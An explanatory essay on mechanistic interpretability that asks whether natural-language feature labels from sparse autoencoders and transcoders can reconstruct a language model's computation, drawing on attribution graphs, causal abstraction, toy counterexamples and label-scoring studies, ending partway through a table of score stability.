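# Whether Natural-Language Feature Descriptions Are Enough to Reconstruct a Language Model's Computation

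## What a feature label is and what it would mean to reconstruct a computation from labels

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of one small part of the activity inside a language model, such as "Texas" or "verbs of returning". Researchers use labels in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work on the inside. The field exists because nobody writes a language model's program by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people specify how the model learns but not what it learns. Training produces an enormous collection of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

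To make sense of those numbers, researchers break the model's activity into units called features and attach a label to each. A large model can have tens of millions of features, too many for people to read through, so a second language model usually writes the labels. Much of the later work relies on this text. Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer looks at a diagram of labelled boxes, and an automated pipeline may pass only the labels to its next stage. Each label describes one internal event in a few words. The model's causal structure consists of which events cause which others and, finally, the output, and it is not obvious how much of that structure the labels preserve.

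### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the model keeps a long list of numbers for each token position and updates it at every layer. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feedforward network (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their results to the list, so the list is a running total of what earlier layers have added. Researchers call this total the residual stream. An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position.

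Many neurons in the feedforward network are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. These directions overlap, but this causes little interference because few concepts occur at once. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token.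 If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the token with certainty in A but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

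A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is the fixed direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢ*(*x*) is how strongly that feature fires. Most of the *fᵢ* are zero on any given token. An encoder computes them from *x* with one layer of weights and sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the *fᵢ*. The penalty keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

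An SAE takes apart what is present at one point in the model, but it gives no simple account of how a layer turns its input into its output. For that there are transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has much the same architecture as an SAE and a different target: given the input to a feedforward layer, it learns to reproduce that layer's output. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature fires, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of an earlier feature *i* to a later feature *j* at the same token is

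(activation of *i*) × (decoder vector of *i* · encoder vector of *j*).

The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. SAE features have no such constant between them, because the path from one to the other runs through the layer's nonlinear neurons, whose response changes with the input. Anyone can compute the connection between two transcoder features without knowing what either feature is about.

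Researchers can sometimes guess a feature's label from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate it. The tokens near the top included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames from Poland and nearby countries.

### How a feature gets its label

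Most labels are based on example texts, a method that goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through the model and showed GPT-4 the 20 that made a given neuron fire most. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of some text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

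Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they collected 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature fired and how strongly, and asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B what the snippets had in common. For one feature, which fired on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or a reversal. Then they gave a scoring model the label and a mixture of snippets, and it had to pick out the ones on which the feature fired. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

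The choice of snippets affects the label. Snippets where a feature activates most strongly tend to produce a specific label that doesn't cover the weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly across the whole activation range could produce labels too broad to be informative.

However the snippets are chosen, the labelling model is given texts on which a feature fires, so its label describes those texts rather than the feature's effect on later computation. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or incrementing a count of sentences, and "fires on periods" would be equally accurate in both cases. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite case, a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding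 text. They call this an output feature, and it needs a label that describes what the model writes when the feature is active.

People also make mistakes when they interpret features from example texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) studied how a model adds small numbers. From the examples alone, the researchers thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". It actually detected inputs where one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so a 5 tended to follow. Such errors are unusually easy to catch in addition because one can plot a feature's response to every pair of numbers below 100, but no such plot exists for, say, different kinds of refusal.

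### Attribution graphs and the Dallas example

*Circuit Tracing* introduces attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build each graph from a substitute model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to all the later ones, and use it to replace the original model's feedforward layers. For each prompt, they then fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed and add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position. These errors appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. With both corrections, the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

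The weight of each arrow in the graph is the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Around a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They can typically remove nine out of ten nodes and lose about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

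Even then, hundreds of nodes may be left, so the researchers group features with related roles into supernodes and treat each as one unit with one name. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features fired on "digital" in different cases and contexts. The model was writing an acronym, so only the initial D mattered, and the researchers put all three in one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand, and mostly labelled them by hand too, because they found human labels more reliable than automated ones. More recent pipelines automate the grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) groups features by their descriptions, and *ADAG* (2026) groups them by their measured influence.

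The standard example comes from a companion paper. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both at once. "Dallas" features excited "Texas" features, "capital" features excited a group named "say a capital", and these paths led to "say Austin". A parallel path also led to "say Austin" without going through the "Texas" features.

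Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself, after settling their labels and groups. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it stopped outputting capitals. They then repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group in its place, the model output "Sacramento".

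This is good evidence that a representation of the state sits between Dallas and the answer, but it is weaker evidence about labels. The labels helped the researchers choose which features to group. The researchers then put a set of directions into the model at chosen strengths, which they had found by running the model on the Oakland prompt. Nobody turned the word "California" into an activation. When the replacement was something other than a US state, the researchers had to push harder to change the answer, and they could not have worked out how much harder from the labels. The example is also selected, since Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

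Still, the result has held up in other models. In a joint project of several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found a Texas step and a Dallas-to-Austin shortcut in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons instead of a dictionary, which suggests that neurons are more useful for this work than their reputation implies. Their tracing method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose by hand 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

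In that circuit, neuron descriptions can match supernode names only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description that is mostly about Houston. The most influential neuron in "say a capital" has a description about the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The name "say a capital" refers to what the neuron does, but the description only covers where in the text it fires. Arora and colleagues connected the two with an experiment on 50 questions of the same form, in which they could flip the model's answer from the capital to the state in most cases by rescaling that one neuron.

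### The dictionary is itself an approximation

A label describes a feature of a particular dictionary, which is trained separately from the model and only approximates it. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers of a small 18-layer model with the largest cross-layer transcoder they had trained for it, without adding back the transcoder's errors. The most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model. Matching the output also doesn't guarantee matching the computation. With the errors added back, the effects of a disturbance one layer later pointed in much the same direction as in the original model (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies then grew from layer to layer.

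Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs instead show features that work as entries in a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues take this as a sign that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in the model. If they are right, a reader could have correct labels for all the lookup entries and still misunderstand how the model adds.

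Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report a result more troubling for labels in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Across 13 open-source transcoders, they found that many features are near-copies of single neurons, and that in the later layers these copies account for around half of all feature firing. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. In a dictionary of a million features, about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. Finally, they compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. The limited agreement between the two came almost entirely from the neuron copies.

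The other features can still be useful. Some of them fire on specific word pairs, or on the colour red, more cleanly than any neuron does, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these things as separate units. The tests also covered only small changes to the input, in mostly single-layer transcoders. But the finding means that a label can accurately describe a feature that would not have existed if the training run had started from different random numbers.

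### Four meanings of "reconstruct"

Whether labels are enough depends on what one wants to reconstruct from them. Reconstruction could mean at least four things, each requiring more from the labels than the one before.

The least demanding form of reconstruction is predicting when a feature fires. Given the label "Texas" and a page of text, a reader or a simulator should be able to mark the words on which the feature is active, and ideally how strongly. The labelling pipeline already tests this. The main evidence comes from its scores and from studies of polysemantic features, for which no single label may be adequate.

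Predicting what a feature does to the output is a separate matter, as the neuron that fires on periods shows. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes between reading a label as an observational claim, that a neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to some concept, and reading it as a causal claim, that the neuron mediates that concept in the model's behaviour. Testing the causal claim requires an intervention, in which researchers change the neuron's value and watch the output. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between a description and the results of such interventions. Fewer studies have used this kind of test. Feldhus and Kopf's survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), lists ten studies that score labels by simulated firing and three that intervene.

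A stronger requirement is to recover which features drive which. The Dallas example is a little too easy, because anyone who knows some American geography could draw the arrows between "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" without examining the model. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is harder to guess, and so is its strength relative to the path through Texas. To recover the connections in general, a reader would have to infer from the labels what the activations and weights give directly, including the many cases where two features sound related but have no connection. Pipelines that build circuit diagrams from labels test whether this can be done.

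The most demanding kind of reconstruction is to run the model from the text. On the Dallas prompt, we would turn descriptions of the active features back into numbers, substitute those numbers for the model's own, and see whether it still outputs "Austin". The text would have to convey how strongly every feature fires simultaneously, along with whatever the dictionary fails to capture and leaves in its error nodes. OpenAI's 2023 work included a small version of this test, which replaced one neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the output changed. Later experiments are more directly relevant, as are natural language autoencoders, which are trained to encode a whole activation as text rather than label features one by one.

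Running the model successfully on activations rebuilt from text would not necessarily reveal how its features are connected. The model's own weights do the rest of the computation, so the model could correctly output "Austin" even if a reader of the text had no idea which features had produced that answer.

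## What labels can leave out in principle

Two networks can have features that fire on the same texts, under the same labels, and still give different answers. Two features are enough to show this. Feature A, labelled "mentions Texas", has the value *a* = 1 on texts that mention Texas and 0 on all others. Feature B, labelled "asks for a capital", fires at strength

*b* = max(0, 3*q* + *wa* − 1).

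Here *q* is 1 if the text asks for a state capital and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight of the only link, from A to B. In one network *w* is +1, and in the other it is −1. Both networks answer "Austin" if *b* is above 2.5.

| Text | A | B, if the link is +1 | B, if the link is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mentions Texas nor asks for a capital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions Texas only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
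| Asks for another state's capital | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks for the capital of Texas | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In both networks, B fires on every text that asks for a capital and on no others, so the two labels are accurate in both. But only the first network answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of Texas.

The firing strengths do contain a clue. In the first network, B fires most strongly on questions about Texas, and a labelling model given only the strongest examples might write "asks for the capital of Texas". There is no such clue when a feature acts directly on the output. Flipping the sign of what that feature adds to a score changes no activation on any text, so even a perfect record of when and how strongly every feature fires would stay the same.

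### Several features under one label

A short label can fit many features, and sometimes the coarser description is the better one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, merging the three "digital" features in the acronym example lost nothing that mattered, because all three promoted the letter D.

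Labels are not enough to reconstruct the computation when features with the same label have different effects. Suppose two features labelled "Texas" both fire at strength 5. For each unit of activation, the first adds 0.8 to the score of "Austin" and the second subtracts 0.6. Their contributions are 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 and 5 × (−0.6) = −3.0, for a total of 1.0.

| Intervention | Joint contribution to "Austin" | Change |
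|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | – |
| Remove the first feature only | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Remove the second feature only | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| Remove both | 0 | −1.0 |

A diagram that merges the two features into one "Texas" node has a single weak arrow to "Austin". It doesn't show that removing only the first feature would lower "Austin" four times as much as removing both, or that removing only the second would raise it. The arrow's sign can also change between prompts. If the first feature fires at 2 and the second at 6, the node contributes 1.6 − 3.6 = −2.0.

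Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid such nodes. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Checking this requires the arrows, not just the descriptions that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses to group features. Researchers have measured cases where features with opposite effects end up in the same group.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the general problem with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Possibilities that an observer can't distinguish with the available operations belong to the same equivalence class, meaning that they fit the evidence equally well. If the two "Texas" features fire on the same texts, reading those texts won't distinguish them, but an intervention can.

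### What a feature responds to and what it does

A feature can have an accurate label and no effect on the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a tiny network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One hidden unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third holds *k*. The output copies only the second unit. "The sum of the first two numbers" is a perfect label for the first unit, and a simulator could use it to predict that unit's value on every input. Yet changing that value would not change the output.

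Joshi and colleagues place this gap on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a feature fires when a text mentions Texas. The next covers the effects of interventions, and the top one covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as what the model would have written on this prompt if the feature had been off. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues put automated labels on the lowest rung, because a successful label predicts when a feature fires on new text but does not confirm what the feature causes.

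This limitation comes from the usual way of writing labels, which names such as "say a capital" already go beyond. To label the more abstract features in the middle layers, Ameisen and colleagues may look at example texts, the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses, and the features connected to it. Such a label can convey the direction of an effect but rarely its size, and one feature usually has several effects. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found basketball features that raised the score of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". A reader might guess the second effect from the label "basketball", but not whether it is large enough to matter.

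### Links in the weights and in attention

Labels describe individual features, and the number of possible links between features grows much faster than the number of features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their small model has ten million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs.

A reader who knows the architecture can use labels to rule out some arrangements of links. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. Suppose a feature adds one input that depends on the first number to another that depends on the second, and fires if the total is positive. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 must together equal its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, since each pair contains the same four inputs. If the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, at least one of the other two totals is positive, so it must also fire on 1+3 or 2+4. A feature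 accurately labeled "the sum is 5" therefore cannot get its input directly from features for the separate numbers. There must be an intermediate step, but the labels don't show which features carry it out.

Reading the links off the weights is not straightforward either. Millions of features share the residual stream, so practically all of them have some connection, including pairs that never fire on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature labelled "say a game name", many had no clear relation to games. The list made more sense after they multiplied each weight *V*ᵢⱼ, from feature *i* to feature *j*, by

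average of (*aᵢaⱼ*) ÷ average of *aⱼ*,

where *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the two activations and the averages run over many texts. The factor is small when *i* is rarely active at the same time as *j*. This correction has its own problems, because it can make a tiny weight look important and it handles inhibition poorly. It also shows that a useful account of the links needs facts about which features fire together, in addition to the weights.

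The original attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". The original graph had a strong arrow from "Sally" features to the output "Sally". That arrow is correct but explains almost nothing, because it doesn't show how the model picked that word out of the earlier text.

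Kamath and colleagues answer this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. An attention head (one of the many units that make up attention in a layer) computes a score for how much one position should draw on another. Leaving aside bias and error terms, the score is a sum over feature pairs:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *qᵢ kⱼ* (*dᵢ* · *W dⱼ*).

Here *qᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* at the position that receives information, *kⱼ* is the activation of feature *j* at the position that supplies it, *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* are the features' directions, and *W* is a matrix of the head's weights. Such a link depends on the two features jointly and on which head connects them.

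For "Sally", the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" in the input to between 3% and 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested generic aunts instead. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" features at the later position interacted with "token after Mary" features at the earlier one, and aunt-name features interacted with each other. Interactions between these two groups contributed little. All of these labels sound related, so someone with only the labels would have no good reason to include two of the possible links and leave out the others.

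### An exact standard for a matching description

Causal abstraction defines precisely when a simple description matches a network. The description has to be an algorithm, with named variables and a rule for computing each one. An alignment assigns each variable to a part of the network and translates the numbers there into values of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state always gives the same state as translating the intervention and performing it on the algorithm. In symbols, τ(*Nᵢ*) = *A*_ω(*i*), where *Nᵢ* is the state of the network after intervention *i*, τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and *A*_ω(*i*) is the state of the algorithm after the translated intervention.

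The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. Geiger and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y*, stores the result at some location, and then adds *z*. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The experimenter then runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the value at that location, and pastes it into the first run. If the location holds *x* + *y*, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An exact match requires the right answer for every pair of inputs, which for single digits means a million pairs. The graded version, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

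A set of labels names variables but gives no rules for computing them, so the reader has to add rules before this test can be applied. In the first toy example, a reader might add the rule that mentioning Texas raises B. To test it, we copy A's value from a question about Ohio into a question about Texas. B falls from 3 to 2 in the network with the +1 link, as the rule predicts, but rises from 1 to 2 in the other network.

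By this standard, a merged "Texas" node that adds 0.2 per unit is an exact abstraction if the two features always fire at equal strength and experimenters only change them together. The test doesn't include removing one feature on its own, because that change has no counterpart in the algorithm. If the features' relative strengths vary between prompts, the node is no longer an exact abstraction, because "Texas is present" sometimes raises the score of "Austin" and sometimes lowers it.

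The alignment between network and algorithm also needs restrictions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some alignment will match any network to any algorithm if alignments can be arbitrarily complicated. They trained such alignments for language models with random weights, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The models could not do the task, yet interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% because the alignment was so complicated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as a question about which operations on a network should count as evidence, and reports no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Tests of labels are less exposed to this problem because the dictionary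 fixes each feature before anyone writes its label, but they would be exposed if researchers could adjust the features until a favoured description passed.

### What longer descriptions could recover

Text can still describe a computation. A description can include signs, strengths and links, and in the extreme case it could list every weight. At seven characters per weight, a model with two billion weights would take 14 billion characters, and someone with enough time could run the model from that text. But the text wouldn't help anyone understand the model better. Geiger and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the weights already give us all the low-level causal facts, and that we want an interpretation because people can't make sense of them. Similarly, a text might uniquely identify a model's internal state without explaining it.

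The useful question is therefore how accuracy changes with the length and kind of description, and the answer depends on what the description is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model and judging it by how well it answers a stated set of causal questions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a measure that suits this purpose, comparing the change in an output score that an explanation predicts for an intervention with the change that actually occurs.

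We can apply this measure to the two "Texas" features by predicting the effect of removing one of them. The labels alone give no basis for a prediction. If the description adds that the features jointly contribute 1.0, a reader would naturally guess that removing either one causes a change of −0.5. The true changes are −4.0 and +3.0, so the guess is off by 3.5 both times. If the description also includes the features' activations and their effects per unit of activation, +0.8 and −0.6, the error falls to zero. More detail about which Texas-related texts make the features fire would not reduce the 3.5 error if both fire on the same texts.

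That only partly weakens the objection that different features can share a label. A longer label of the ordinary kind can separate features that fire on different texts, but separating features that fire on the same texts requires a different kind of information.

Effects on the output are relatively easy to add to a label. Madsen and colleagues built a model, Steerling-8B, whose final scores are by design a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, so the contributions predict exactly what happens when someone edits a concept at that stage. These numerical effects can be correct even when the descriptions are incomplete, as in their example of a variable described as "sports" that also carries information about gender.

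However, a single number per feature is not enough to recover the structure. In another small network from the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues, the input is (3, 4, 5, 2) and two hidden units each have the value 7. One unit adds 3 and 4, and the other adds 5 and 2. Each contributes 7 to the answer, 14, so a description that gives only a unit's value and contribution would be the same for both, even though changing the first input from 3 to 4 would affect only the first unit.

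Links are the hardest part to put into words, but text can still help, and a description can be short if it covers one prompt or one narrow task. Kamath and colleagues list the feature pairs behind an attention score in order of size, with each feature's description beside it. These lists let them explain the "Sally" example. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features and measures how much remains unexplained. For small-number addition, Ameisen and colleagues found that most links became interpretable once they kept only the features active on such problems.

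The description becomes longer when it has to cover what happens under interventions. Attention scores at different positions compete, so explaining why a head attended to one word may require explaining why it did not attend to the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. Other heads can also compensate for a change. In the "Sally" experiment, the researchers needed to alter fewer than half as many heads for the same effect when they held the remaining heads' attention fixed. The strength given for a link is therefore accurate only under stated conditions about which other parts of the model can respond. Those strengths and conditions have to come from the activations and weights, so a pipeline that receives only ordinary labels cannot add them later.

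## How well labels predict when a feature fires

Researchers usually judge a label by comparing it with the feature's recorded activity, without changing anything inside the model. Most of the evidence about label quality comes from these observational tests, which take little compute.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The simulation score, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL, is the Pearson correlation between a feature's true activations and those a simulator predicts from the feature's label. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. A feature fires on very little text, so testers usually mix the texts on which it fires most strongly with some random ones.

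Paulo and colleagues introduced two yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model picks out the passages in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are already marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marked words fit the label. Both tests ignore how strongly the feature fires. They argue that this discards little information, because SAE features are active so rarely that most of the variation in their activity is between firing and not firing.

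All three scores depend on which texts go into the test. Suppose a feature fires strongly on "Texas" and more weakly on the names of other states, but not on the names of cities. A labelling model that is given only the strongest examples will write "Texas", and a simulator using that label will reasonably predict that the feature fires on "Houston" too.

| Test | Word | True activation | Predicted from "Texas" |
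|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples plus random words | Texas | 10 | 10 |
| | Texas | 9 | 10 |
| | dog | 0 | 0 |
| | the | 0 | 0 |
| Wider range of text | Texas | 9 | 10 |
| | Ohio | 5 | 0 |
| | Utah | 5 | 0 |
| | Iowa | 4 | 0 |
| | Houston | 0 | 8 |
| | the | 0 | 0 |

On the first four words, the correlation is above 0.99. If we treat each word as a separate passage, detection is also right on all four. On the other six words, the correlation is 0.26, and detection is right on only two.

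Paulo and colleagues had a model label the same feature twice, using different samples of examples. Its first label, based on the feature's strongest examples, described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Its second, based on examples from the whole range of activation, added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television show. On test passages from the whole range, the second label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider sample doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the model used it to write a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the label from the strongest examples scored 0.89.

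### The interpretability illusion

Researchers knew that a feature's strongest examples could mislead before anyone used language models to write labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran a large set of sentences through the model and read the ones on which a given neuron fired most. For neuron 221, these included questions about the meaning of songs. When they repeated this with 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles, although either dataset alone could have suggested a convincing label.

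Neuron 221 was not unusual in this study, where neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, according to a later survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the fact that ordinary text datasets each cover only a small part of possible English. Sentences from the same dataset tend to cluster together inside the model, so the sentences that activate a neuron most may share a trait that reflects the dataset as much as the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

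Two years later, most of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL failed even without a change of dataset. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had a label with a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the great majority of labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence.

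A low score doesn't always mean that the label is bad, since the neuron may have several unrelated meanings or the simulator may be weak. Feldhus and Kopf worry, conversely, that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns. The choice of simulator does seem to affect simulation scores, which were higher on average when Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 3.1 70B. Detection and fuzzing scores hardly depended on which of the two models did the scoring.

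### What scores for SAE features show

Labels for SAE features predict firing better than labels for neurons do, but the predictions are still often wrong. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they used 100 passages in which it fired, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, and 100 in which it did not. The median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51. With a typical label, the scoring model misjudged about one passage in four. It made more mistakes on passages where the feature fired weakly.

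The same label can also score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in sentences such as "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". Its label, which mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing because a marked "is" is easy to identify as a linking verb. It scores 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it doesn't specify which of the many sentences with such a verb make the feature fire. The label of another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to tell a link from ordinary text, but simulation requires predicting which parts of the link the feature fires on.

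The harder of these tests is usually the relevant one for reconstruction, because someone working from labels has to decide where a feature fires and how strongly, without marks in the text. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their texts, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection), but this isn't enough to decide which score to prefer.

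The passages where the feature doesn't fire are another weak point. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so random passages are usually about something else. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in financial news. The labels "the word 'bank'" and "'bank' in financial news" would get nearly the same score, because few of the random passages would contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the negative examples from texts that activate similar features, and they cite work in which many labels failed to tell such features apart. Testing on random passages also doesn't show how many false alarms a label would cause over a whole corpus, which matters when running a model on predicted activations.

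Scores for individual features turn out to be unstable as well. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features at a time in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the pipeline and keeping the rest fixed. They measured stability by the intraclass correlation,

variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features).

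The intraclass correlation coefficient is 1 if each feature's score stays the same whatever the experimenter changes, and about 0 if a feature's scores differ from each other as much as they differ from other features' scores. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which example texts were drawn | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
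| Collection the texts came from | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

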